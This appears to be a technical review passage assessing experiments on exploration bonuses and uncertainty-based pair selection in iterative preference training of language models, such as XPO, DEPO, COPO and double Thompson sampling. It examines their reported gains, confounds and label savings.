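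In the third round, the bonus weight was zero, so both arms trained with the same loss. XPO's final advantage must therefore have come from the earlier rounds, through either the comparisons its policies had collected or any weights carried over. This makes the round a nearly ideal test of whether exploration produces better data.

But the bonus was very small. At the start of training, the DPO loss pushes up the log-probability of each winning answer with a weight of $\tau/2 = 0.05$. The bonus pushes log-probabilities down with a weight of 0.00001, about 5,000 times less. If the code follows the printed objective, the two would be equally strong only on pairs whose fitted reward gap had reached about 9. The bonus always pushes in the same direction, while DPO's pushes on winners and losers partly cancel, so a small bonus could still have some effect over a long run. Still, a term this small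 seems unlikely to change the policy's answers much, and a 2-point gain is within the seed-to-seed variation the researchers describe.

The experiment also differed from the algorithm in the proof because the current policy wrote both answers in each pair and the reference policy wrote neither, so the guarantee does not cover the tested version.

Other benchmarks do not show a consistent benefit. XPO beat the baseline on all five academic benchmarks in Xie and colleagues' main table but trailed it on all four additional benchmarks in the appendix. Averaged over the nine, XPO scored 59.6 and the baseline 59.5.

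The largest gain on an academic benchmark was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The baseline's score fell from 77.8 after the first round to 72.9 after the third, while XPO's stayed near 76. Xie and colleagues treat the fall as something that exploration avoids. But in Zhang and colleagues' later experiment, which used the same starting model and a different labeller, the score for DPO without a bonus rose slightly, from 76.7 to 77.4. So training without exploration doesn't always cause a fall.

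Xie and colleagues also compared XPO with the final model from Dong and colleagues' recipe, which generates eight answers per prompt and pairs the best with the worst. That model scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval 2, 4.4 points above the two-answer baseline and 2.4 above XPO, but it used four times as many generated answers. On Arena-Hard it scored 23.1, below both XPO (27.2) and the baseline (24.9). The extra answers therefore helped more than the bonus only on AlpacaEval 2.

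### DEPO in 2026

Zhang and colleagues compared four arms: DPO without a bonus, XPO, the bonus from SE-POPO, and DEPO. All arms used the same starting model, prompts and labeller, and the current policy wrote both answers in every pair. DEPO adds an uncertainty width to SE-POPO's bonus. To compute the width, they averaged the starting model's internal activations over the words of an answer and projected the result down to 512 numbers, which served as the answer's features.

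The reward model that supplied the training labels scored the policies' answers to two sets of prompts, one from the same source as the training prompts and one from AlpacaEval 2. The evaluation also included the standard AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench benchmarks, which use a different model as the judge.

| Average score from the labeller, AlpacaEval prompts | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
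|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | −6.02 | −3.34 | −0.02 |
| XPO | −5.79 | −2.60 | 0.64 |
| SE-POPO's bonus | −5.68 | −2.45 | 0.60 |
| DEPO | −5.61 | −2.18 | 0.66 |

After three rounds, the three bonuses scored almost the same on this measure, about 0.6 to 0.7 above DPO, which had gained 7.9 over the starting model. They differed more on the standard AlpacaEval 2 test, where XPO scored 38.2, SE-POPO's bonus 40.1 and DEPO 41.6.

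Zhang and colleagues' results for the three older methods are too close to Chen and colleagues' to count as an independent replication. On AlpacaEval 2, Zhang and colleagues report 36.14, 38.23 and 40.13 for DPO, XPO and SE-POPO's bonus, and Chen and colleagues report 36.10, 38.23 and 40.12. Separate runs with a spread of about 0.6 would rarely agree to within 0.04 for all three methods. The average rewards also match to two decimal places in most rounds.

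It is also doubtful that the uncertainty width caused DEPO's advantage over SE-POPO's bonus. Zhang and colleagues rescale the widths so that the median is always about 0.02, whereas in theory it should shrink. The practical loss leaves out the policy's own answer, as SE-POPO's does, so each pair contributes a term of the form

$$\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(-\tau\log\frac{\pi(a')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a')} + \text{width}\right),$$

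where $a'$ is the sampler's answer. (The printed version has a plus sign before $\tau$, which would make the bonus raise the probability of the sampler's answers. This is probably a misprint.) The width does not depend on the policy being trained, so it affects training only by changing how hard the term pushes on $a'$. The slope of the sigmoid changes by a factor of at most $e^{\text{width}}$, which is 2% for a typical pair and 22% for a pair with ten times the typical width. DEPO's loss is therefore almost the same as SE-POPO's for most pairs, and the 1.4-point difference between them on AlpacaEval 2 probably reflects tuning or chance.

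Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on the bonus, and their results are more worrying when set beside the arm without one:

| Bonus weight $\alpha$ | Win rate, training-like prompts | Average score, training-like prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | Average score, AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | 72.5 | −2.36 | 91.2 | −0.02 |
| $\sqrt{T}/10$ | 72.2 | −3.89 | 90.2 | −1.06 |
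| $\sqrt{T/2}$ | 73.5 | −2.33 | 91.4 | −0.57 |
| $\sqrt{T}$ (the default) | 74.1 | −1.94 | 92.8 | 0.66 |
| $2\sqrt{T}$ | 72.4 | −3.54 | 89.6 | −1.33 |

They conclude that raising the weight from zero improves performance. But only the default weight beat DPO, which has no bonus, on all four measures, and the smallest and largest weights did worse than DPO on all four. A bonus a tenth as strong as the default should score somewhere between DPO and the default. Instead, it lowered the average score on the training-like prompts by 1.5, several times the ± values in the main results. Either the runs vary more than those values suggest, or the bonus has an erratic effect.

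Choosing the weight on the same measures that the paper reports also overstates the bonus's benefit. If four settings were equally good and differed only by chance, the best-scoring one would on average score about one standard deviation above its true value. DPO has no bonus weight to tune, so it doesn't get this advantage.

The KL weight mattered much less. Zhang and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, adjusting the bonus weight to match, and the final win rate on AlpacaEval prompts stayed between 92.1 and 92.8. According to the proofs, a bonus should help more as the KL weight falls. The experiments did not test this, which would have required varying the KL weight in the DPO arm too and checking whether the gap between the arms widened.

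Zhang and colleagues' last experiment avoids the problem of an imperfect labeller. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and the program that passed more test cases won each comparison. DEPO solved 62.5% of the easy problems, 18.8% of the medium ones and 9.7% of the hard ones, compared with 57.6%, 14.5% and 8.7% for DPO. XPO's gains over DPO were less than one point on each. DEPO gained the fewest points on hard problems, although a bonus should be most useful where the current policy seldom writes a good answer. This may be because two programs for a hard problem often both fail every test. The tie-break then favours the program with fewer compilation or runtime errors, which is weak evidence that it is close to a solution.

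### How the gap changes over three rounds

If a bonus works by improving the comparisons, its advantage should be near zero after the first round and grow afterwards. An advantage already present after the first round must have another cause. The table gives the score with the bonus minus the score without it. The last two rows use the labeller's average score, and the others use percentage points.

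| Method and measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, AlpacaEval 2 | −1.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| XPO, Arena-Hard | −0.5 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| SELM on Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 2.1 |
| SELM on Llama-3, AlpacaEval 2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.5 |
| COPO on Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| COPO on Llama-3, AlpacaEval 2 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| COPO on Llama-3 with a fifth of the data, AlpacaEval 2 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
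| COPO's bonus added to KTO, AlpacaEval 2 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| SE-POPO, AlpacaEval prompts | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| DEPO, AlpacaEval prompts | 0.41 | 1.16 | 0.68 |

The XPO and SELM results fit what we would expect from better data. But SELM's whole advantage appeared in the third round, and a single late jump of 1.5 to 2 points could also be noise.

COPO's results on Zephyr do not fit this explanation. In the first round, the labeller ranked one answer from the starting model alongside two existing answers from UltraFeedback, so the bonus had not yet influenced any comparison. COPO still finished that round 5.9 points ahead, and its lead then shrank. The same happened when Bai and colleagues added the bonus to KTO, a training objective that uses individual answers marked good or bad instead of pairs.

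Bai and colleagues' experiment with 20% of UltraFeedback is the best evidence in this group that exploration improves data. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on this subset, reasoning that a policy's own exploration matters more when existing answers cover less. COPO's lead over DPO grew from 1.7 to 3.6 points over the three rounds, while SELM's stayed at about 1. That 1.9-point growth is smaller than the variation between seeds that Xie and colleagues describe, and Bai and colleagues give no error bars.

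Between the second and third rounds, the gap widened in five rows of the table and narrowed in the other five. Three rounds are too few to tell whether the gap would keep growing. The bonus can affect only the comparisons collected in the second and third rounds, while the proofs cover hundreds or thousands of rounds. An optimistic policy may also need more rounds to make up for what it loses by exploring early.

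Short loops could therefore hide a real benefit. But the scores give no evidence that exploration hurts performance at first and that performance later recovers. Zhang and colleagues suggest this pattern because scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell in the second round and partly recovered in the third. The fall was largest for DPO, which has no exploration bonus, so exploration can't be the cause.

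### Fine-tuning, labellers and answer length

COPO and its baselines differed in more than the bonus. Bai and colleagues had limited computing power, so they trained COPO with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Their DPO and SELM results come from training all of the model's weights. LoRA may have helped COPO by limiting how far the model could drift in each round, which would explain why COPO was already ahead after the first round.

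Their test of different bonus weights gives a better comparison, because COPO itself doesn't change apart from the weight. They ran it on Llama-3:

| Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all weights trained | 30.9 | 33.9 | 33.2 |
| COPO, bonus weight 0.01 | 32.9 | 33.2 | 33.8 |
| COPO, bonus weight 0.1 (the default) | 33.7 | 34.3 | 35.5 |
| COPO, bonus weight 0.5 | 33.7 | 34.6 | 34.8 |

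With a bonus weight of only 0.01, COPO was 2.0 points ahead of DPO after the first round, so most of its 2.8-point lead at a weight of 0.1 may have little to do with exploration. The difference between the two weights grew from 0.8 points to 1.1 and then 1.8 over the three rounds, as expected if the bonus improved the data. On this evidence, the bonus accounts for about 1.8 points of the final 2.4-point lead. A run with LoRA and no bonus would have settled how much the bonus contributed.

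On Zephyr, the researchers chose a weight of 0.01, ten times smaller than on Llama-3, and reported a much larger gain. This is another reason to suspect LoRA, though the two starting models also differ.

COPO's sampling may make the bonus look more useful than it would be elsewhere. Bai and colleagues generated answers at temperature zero, so the model always picked the most likely next word and gave the same answer to a prompt every time. This removes passive exploration, although a bonus can still change which answer is most likely. They ran online DPO with the same settings apart from the counting network, so its data may have been just as narrow.

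A simpler way to add variety is to sample five answers from the policy and pick the best. This raised the score on Llama-3 by 1.0 points over online DPO, compared with 2.4 for COPO.

The choice of labeller mattered more than the bonus. Replacing PairRM (0.4 billion parameters) with an 8-billion-parameter reward model raised SELM's score from 34.7 to 39.2 and COPO's from 35.5 to 41.8. Bai and colleagues suggest that COPO gained more because it collects more varied answers, which a weak labeller cannot judge accurately. If so, exploration can add more than experiments with small labellers show. Bai and colleagues did not run DPO without a bonus with the stronger labeller, so the gain from the bonus in that setting is unknown.

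The bonuses also made answers slightly longer. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the average answer on AlpacaEval 2 grew from 1,182 characters for the starting model to 2,257 after three rounds of DPO, 2,346 with XPO and 2,358 with SE-POPO. Most of the growth came from DPO, and the bonuses added about 4%. Length may still have inflated the reward model's scores, which are not corrected for it. SE-POPO's lead in average score was largest after the second round, when its answers were also longest relative to DPO's (257 extra characters, compared with 152 after the first round and 101 after the third).

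On Llama-3, COPO's and DPO's final answers both averaged 1,930 characters, so length does not explain COPO's gain. On Zephyr, COPO's answers grew by 84 characters in the third round. Its uncorrected win rate rose, but its length-corrected win rate fell from 27.2 to 26.9. Bai and colleagues think the exploration term may encourage longer answers because such answers look novel.

Chen et al. and Zhang et al. both report some scores from the same reward model that labelled the training pairs. Chen et al. justify this by arguing that, in practice, the same people supply the labels and judge the result. But a policy that explores may find more of a reward model's errors to exploit.

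The results give little support to this worry. If the bonuses mainly helped the policy exploit the labeller, the gain should be largest on the labeller's scale. By the labeller's scores on the AlpacaEval prompts, SE-POPO and DEPO added 8% to 9% to DPO's gain over the starting model. On the standard AlpacaEval 2 test, which uses an independent judge, they added 16% and 21%.

The independent judges disagree, though. On MT-Bench, where a judge model scores answers to multi-turn questions out of ten, SE-POPO scored 8.39, DPO 8.28 and XPO 8.21. None of these differences is meaningful, because Zhang and colleagues' figures for the same test have ± values of 0.34 to 0.41. On the nine academic tasks in Chen and colleagues' comparison, SE-POPO was best on four, DPO on three and XPO on two, about what chance would produce.

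### Whether a bonus widens coverage

Final scores are indirect evidence about exploration, since a policy can improve for many other reasons. Zhang and colleagues went further and measured how widely each method's labelled pairs were spread over the 512 features. They started from the sum of $\psi\psi^\top$ over all pairs, the matrix behind the uncertainty width. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ measure how much the pairs differ in each of $d$ independent directions. The effective dimension, as a share of $d$, is

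$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{d\,\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

This equals 1 if the pairs differ equally in every direction and $1/d$ if they differ in only one. The researchers also computed the share of the total in the ten or fifty largest directions, which is lower when the pairs are more evenly spread.

| Method | Effective dimension, share of $d$ | Share in the 10 largest directions | Share in the 50 largest directions |
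|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| XPO | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| SE-POPO's bonus | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| DEPO | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

All three measures rank DPO as the narrowest and DEPO as the broadest, which supports the claim that a bonus widens coverage. But the columns are inconsistent. If ten directions hold 69% of the total, the sum of squared eigenvalues is at least $0.69^2/10$ of the squared total, so the effective dimension is at most $10/0.69^2$, about 21. With 512 features, that is 4% of $d$, not 73%. No other value of $d$ would fix this, because the fifty largest directions hold less than the whole total, so $d$ must be above 50 and the effective dimension could be at most 41% of it. At least one column therefore doesn't follow its stated definition, and the sizes of the differences can't be trusted.

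Even a correct version of this table would not settle the main question. The measure gives equal weight to every direction, including those that affect wording but not quality. It also ignores the overall size of the feature differences, so if every pair differed half as much in every feature, the table would be unchanged even though each label would carry about a quarter of the information. The comparison also favours DEPO by design, because DEPO's bonus uses the same features.

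Bai and colleagues tracked the average size of COPO's count-based bonus during training as a measure of how novel the answers were. A large bonus weight led the policy to collect novel answers in the first two rounds, and the average fell in the third. A small weight spread the novelty more evenly over the rounds. They plotted only runs with a bonus, so the plot does not show how much the bonus increased novelty.

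Neither group measured the error in the reward estimate, which the theory concerns. They could have fitted the same reward model separately to each method's labels and tested it on pairs that none of the policies had generated. If exploration had collected more informative comparisons, the reward model fitted to them would predict the labeller's choices better, regardless of how the final policies scored.

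### Pessimistic collection

None of the four papers compares pessimistic, greedy and optimistic policies in the same loop. The argument that pessimistic collection slows later rounds therefore rests on the theory and on related comparisons, such as Wolf and colleagues' experiment with iterated training.

The closest comparison in these papers is between two versions of iterative DPO that Chen and colleagues ran without a bonus. In one, the current policy wrote both answers. In the other, the reference policy wrote the second answer in every pair.

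| Who writes the two answers | Win rate against the reference policy, round 2 | Win rate, round 3 | Average score, round 2 | Average score, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy, both | 87.0 | 91.2 | −3.35 | −0.02 |
| Current policy and reference policy | 86.8 | 89.4 | −4.09 | −2.63 |

The printed table reverses the two average scores for round three. The order given here matches Chen and colleagues' discussion and DPO's score of −0.02 in their main results. Zhang and colleagues also ran this comparison with DEPO's bonus and reached the same conclusion. Their average scores for pairs with the reference policy are again −4.09 and −2.63, so this may not be an independent test either.

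By the third round, using the reference policy had lowered the average score by 2.6 points, about four times as much as SE-POPO's bonus had raised it. Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to lopsided comparisons, since the policy was already beating the reference 87% of the time after the second round.

Pessimism makes pairs too similar, not too uneven, so the experiment doesn't show how much a pessimistic policy would lose. It does suggest that the choice of pairs matters more than a bonus, at least over three rounds.

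A fairly simple direct test would run COPO's loop with a positive, a zero and a negative weight on its bonus. The zero weight would give the greedy policy, and the negative weight would penalize unfamiliar answers. All three loops would share a starting model, a labeller, a KL weight and a labelling budget. In the last round, all three would have to train with the weight at zero, as XPO did. Otherwise, a pessimistic final policy's caution on the test prompts might raise or lower its score, even if its comparisons were just as informative.

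## Experiments that change only which pairs are labelled

An exploration bonus in the training loss changes the policy itself. Another way to explore is to have the policy write many candidate answers to each prompt, then use an uncertainty estimate to choose which two people compare. The policy can stay greedy, or even pessimistic, because the selection rule affects only the comparisons.

### A test with 100 candidates per prompt

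*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) reported the first large test of this idea, run at Google DeepMind. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 candidate answers to each prompt, and a selection rule picked two. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on Anthropic's human comparisons stood in for a human labeller. After every 32 labels, the researchers updated the learner's own reward model, a small network on top of Gemini Nano's internal representation of each answer.

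The experiment tests an extreme form of caution, because Gemini Nano, which wrote the candidate answers, was never updated. To score a selection rule, the researchers had Gemini Nano write 100 answers to a new prompt, kept the one that the learned reward model ranked highest, and measured how often the labeller would prefer it to a single ordinary answer. By the earlier formula for best-of-$n$ sampling, this policy has a KL divergence from the reference of at most 3.6.

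For the uncertainty estimate, the researchers trained ten copies of the small network from different random starting weights. A penalty pulled each copy back towards its own starting weights, so the copies kept disagreeing wherever the labels had not settled the reward. They compared four selection rules:

| Rule | Which two of the 100 candidates people compare | Uses uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Passive exploration | Two at random | No |
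| Boltzmann sampling | Two at random, with higher estimated rewards more likely | No |
| Infomax | The pair whose predicted win rate varies most across the ten networks | Yes |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two answers that different networks rank first | Yes |

### Double Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one. The double version does this for both answers in a pair:

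1. Pick one of the ten networks at random and take the candidate that it scores highest.
2. Pick a network at random again and take its highest-scoring candidate.
3. If the two candidates are the same, repeat step 2, up to 30 times.
4. If they are still the same, choose the second answer at random from the candidates.

In the earlier three-answer example, the estimated rewards were 0 for A, 0.3 for B (width 0.1) and 0.2 for C (width 0.8). If a width is two standard errors, B has a 60% chance of being the best answer, C has a 40% chance, and A has almost none. Double Thompson sampling would therefore compare B with C nearly every time when both are candidates. This is the most useful pair, and choosing it requires no change to the policy.

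Infomax would make the same choice here, but it chooses a less useful pair if we add a poor answer, D, with an estimated reward of −1.5 and a width of 1.6. The predicted win rate of C against D has a standard deviation of about 0.13, compared with 0.10 for C against B, so infomax compares C with D. But D has only about a 1% chance of being the best answer, and double Thompson sampling would include it in about 3% of pairs. Dwaracherla and colleagues point out that infomax collects information about rewards whether or not it helps to find the best answer.

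Ten networks can represent uncertainty only coarsely. If an answer has a 10% chance of being the best, there is a 35% chance that none of ten independent networks ranks it first. Even so, Dwaracherla and colleagues found little improvement from larger ensembles.

### How many labels the rules needed

Double Thompson sampling did best, averaged over five runs. It needed roughly 3,000 labels to reach the win rate that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Boltzmann sampling was the best of the tested rules without an uncertainty estimate. Dwaracherla and colleagues plot the label counts for infomax and Boltzmann sampling but don't state them.

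Boltzmann sampling is the more informative baseline because it also concentrates on promising answers. It worked best at low temperatures, where it mostly compared answers with high estimated rewards. Double Thompson sampling's advantage over it must therefore come mainly from the uncertainty estimate. After 40,000 labels, a single network and the ensemble predicted individual labels about equally well, so greater accuracy on individual labels does not explain the ensemble's advantage. The ensemble was much better at predicting pairs of labels jointly, which tests whether a model captures how its errors are correlated.

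A tenfold saving in labels can correspond to a modest difference in quality. Suppose passive exploration reaches a win rate of 70% with 3,000 labels and 75% with 30,000. A rule that reaches 75% with 3,000 labels uses a tenth of the labels, but it is only five points better than passive exploration with 3,000 labels. The tenfold saving is therefore compatible with the small gains from exploration bonuses in the previous section, where the experiments compared scores at equal budgets.

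The passive exploration baseline may also have been weak, because the learner trained only on its latest 3,200 labels and so never fitted a reward model to all 30,000 at once. Passive exploration might have needed fewer labels if the learner had kept them all.

Using fewer labels requires more computation and more rounds. At 100 candidates per prompt, 3,000 labels require 300,000 answers, whereas passive exploration needs 60,000 answers for 30,000 labels. Collecting 3,000 labels in batches of 32 also requires 94 updates of the reward model, which would take nearly two years at one a week.

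### Selection combined with a changing policy

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, from the same group, repeated the test with a policy that learns. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 varied prompts, with a stand-in labeller built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They compared four methods:

- **Offline.** The starting model writes every pair. The researchers then fit the reward model, and after that the policy.
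- **Periodic.** They retrain both models after every 25,600 labels, and the new policy writes the next pairs.
- **Online.** They adjust both models after every 64 labels. The current policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the labeller compares two of them at random.
- **Information-directed.** This works like the online method, but the labeller compares the two of the 16 answers whose predicted win rate varies most across 100 small networks.

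The last method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. It selects pairs by infomax, which had lost to double Thompson sampling in 2024. Infomax may have succeeded here because the policy improves during training, so fewer of its candidates are poor answers that infomax could waste labels on.

The tenfold saving does not isolate the effect of exploration, because offline training also lacks fresh answers, frequent updates and the "affirmative nudge", a small constant added to every training signal in the online methods. Without the nudge, online training improved for a while and then collapsed.

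Comparing the information-directed method with the online method isolates the effect of selection. Asghari and colleagues plot a curve for each and describe the information-directed gain as large. The Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter article, reports that the periodic and online methods helped but did not close the gap. Selection therefore seems to add something beyond what fresh data provides in this experiment, but the tenfold figure overstates how much.

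Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would need 1 million labels to match offline training on 1 billion, a 1,000-fold reduction. They fit a curve of the form $1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$, where $n$ is the number of labels, to each method's win rate and extend it. The projection implies that each time their method's labels double, offline training needs about 4.5 times as many labels to match it, and that this continues far beyond the data. The largest offline run used 200,000 labels, and a billion is 5,000 times that. The same simulated labeller supplied the training labels and judged the results.

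Their examples do show what the rule selects. One prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. Among 16 answers, the pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." Only the second comparison could teach the reward model anything about the right answer. The reward model had not seen any labels yet, so its uncertainty came from randomly initialised networks, and the rule was in effect selecting pairs of answers that the model represented differently.

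In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, a different group, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), combined Thompson sampling with direct training of the policy. They tested the method on summarisation, with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. The results are a useful check because the baseline, passive online training, already used fresh answers. With DPO, their method needed fewer labels than either this baseline or XPO to reach the same win rate. As with the bonuses, the researchers were comparing their own method with others'.

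Liu and colleagues also object to the 2024 test's use of double Thompson sampling. The rule tries to make both answers good. As with the enhancer, this matters only if people use the answers, but Dwaracherla and colleagues scored only the learned model.

### Choosing a whole batch of pairs

Both Google DeepMind tests adjusted the reward model after a few dozen labels, which a human labelling project could hardly do. *Experimental design*, the branch of statistics concerned with choosing measurements, offers a way to select many pairs at once. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) combines it with randomised exploration. The paper studies general reinforcement learning with linear rewards, where people compare sequences of actions instead of texts.

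Their method keeps the matrix $\Sigma$ from the definition of the uncertainty width and works in batches:

1. Draw reward weights at random around the current estimate, with a wider spread in directions that the labels have left uncertain.
2. Train a policy for the drawn weights. Pair one of its action sequences with one from the greedy policy, but don't ask for a label yet.
3. Repeat until labelling every waiting pair would multiply the determinant of $\Sigma$ by more than $1 + C$, where $C$ is a constant chosen in advance.
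4. Select the pair that raises the determinant most, then the next, and so on. The same pair can come up more than once. Stop when the determinant reaches the value that labelling every pair once would have given, or when the selection is as large as the batch.
5. Collect all the selected labels in parallel and refit the reward estimate.

The determinant summarises how much the labels reveal in all directions together. Adding a pair with feature difference $\psi$ changes it by a known factor:

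$$\det(\Sigma + \psi\psi^\top) = \det(\Sigma)\,\big(1 + \psi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\psi\big).$$

The last term is the square of the pair's width, without the multiplier $c$, so step 4 always selects the pair with the largest width.

In the first section's example, 99 past labels on politeness gave $\Sigma$ diagonal entries of 100 for politeness and 1 for the use of a worked example, so the determinant is 100. Let $C = 1$, and suppose the next 99 pairs differ only in politeness and the hundredth only in the use of a worked example. Labelling each pair once would give entries of 199 and 2 and a determinant of 398. Labelling only the hundredth pair, three times, would give entries of 100 and 4 and a determinant of 400, so the method collects three labels instead of 100. The width for worked examples falls from $c$ to $0.5c$, whereas labelling every pair once would reduce it only to $0.71c$. The three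 labels should come from different people, since one person would probably give the same verdict each time.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that, leaving out logarithms, regret over $T$ rounds is at most of order

$$\sqrt{(1+C)\,\kappa\,d^3\,T},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\kappa$ corresponds to the $1/\gamma$ in the enhancer proofs. This regret counts both policies in each pair and has no KL penalty, so it is not comparable with the logarithmic bounds for greedy sampling. The number of batches grows only with $d\log T$. With ten features, $C = 1$ and the remaining constants set to 1, it is at most about 100 for 10,000 rounds.

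Searching for the most uncertain policy is intractable in general, so random draws replace the search. The proof requires only some of the draws to be optimistic, and it shows that each draw is optimistic with probability at least 8.6%. Using random draws adds an extra factor of $\sqrt{d}$ to the regret.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that selecting pairs this way worsens the regret bound by at most a constant factor. The theorem does not guarantee any saving in labels. In the worst case, a method with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ needs a number of labels proportional to $T$.

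The experiment used a simulated cart that balances a pole, with labels computed from the simulator's true reward. Over ten runs with at most 150 labels each, all versions of the method performed almost as well as ordinary training on the true reward. The version with experimental design performed best and needed far fewer labels than the others. This is encouraging, but the task is very different from language tasks, and the method requires a separately trained policy for every pair.

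### The limit set by the candidates

Training a policy for each random reward has one advantage over choosing from a pool, which is that the new policy may do things the current policy almost never does. A selection rule can only pick answers that the policy has written. If the policy writes a certain kind of answer with probability $p$, the chance that at least one appears among $N$ candidates is

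$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

The table gives this chance for two candidates (passive exploration) and for the pool sizes in the two Google DeepMind tests. The last column gives the pool size needed to contain such an answer 95% of the time, about $3/p$.

| How often the policy writes the answer | 2 candidates | 16 candidates | 100 candidates | Candidates for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 19% | 81% | 99.997% | 29 |
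| 1 in 100 | 2% | 15% | 63% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 1.6% | 9.5% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 22,000 | 0.009% | 0.07% | 0.45% | 66,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0002% | 0.0016% | 0.01% | 3 million |

Even a perfect rule can therefore include a given rare answer in at most $N/2$ times as many pairs as passive exploration does, which is 50 times as many for 100 candidates and 8 times as many for 16.

A pessimistic policy runs into this limit quickly. In the earlier example where the reference policy writes C 1% of the time, the greedy policy writes it 0.7% of the time and the pessimistic policy about once in 170,000 answers. With 100 candidates per prompt, at least one is C for 63% of prompts under the reference policy, 51% under the greedy policy, and about one prompt in 1,700 under the pessimistic policy. So developers who want to deploy a pessimistic policy would do better to generate candidates with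 the reference policy or a greedy policy. Neither Google DeepMind test included a pessimistic policy.

The relevant probability is that of the uncertain feature, which can appear on many prompts, not that of one exact text. If one answer in a million contains the feature, a run with 20,000 prompts and 100 candidates each would produce about two such answers. Two comparisons might teach the reward model to detect the feature but would not be enough to determine its value.

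Sampling more candidates doesn't help if the sampling method excludes the answer. Asghari and colleagues sampled each token (a word or part of a word) from the policy's five most likely next tokens, so an answer that needs a token outside those five at any point cannot appear in the pool. The policy changes during training, though, so an answer that is excluded at first may become possible later.

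The 2024 test could not have revealed this limit, because Dwaracherla and colleagues chose the final answers from 100 samples of the same unchanged model. An answer too rare to appear in the pool during training would also seldom have been available in the evaluation. Liu and colleagues criticise such designs because a fixed model writes all the answers, which makes coverage "a critical concern". Their own method updates the policy as labels arrive. *PILAF* (2025) designs the distribution from which the answers in each pair are drawn, instead of choosing among answers that an ordinary policy has written.
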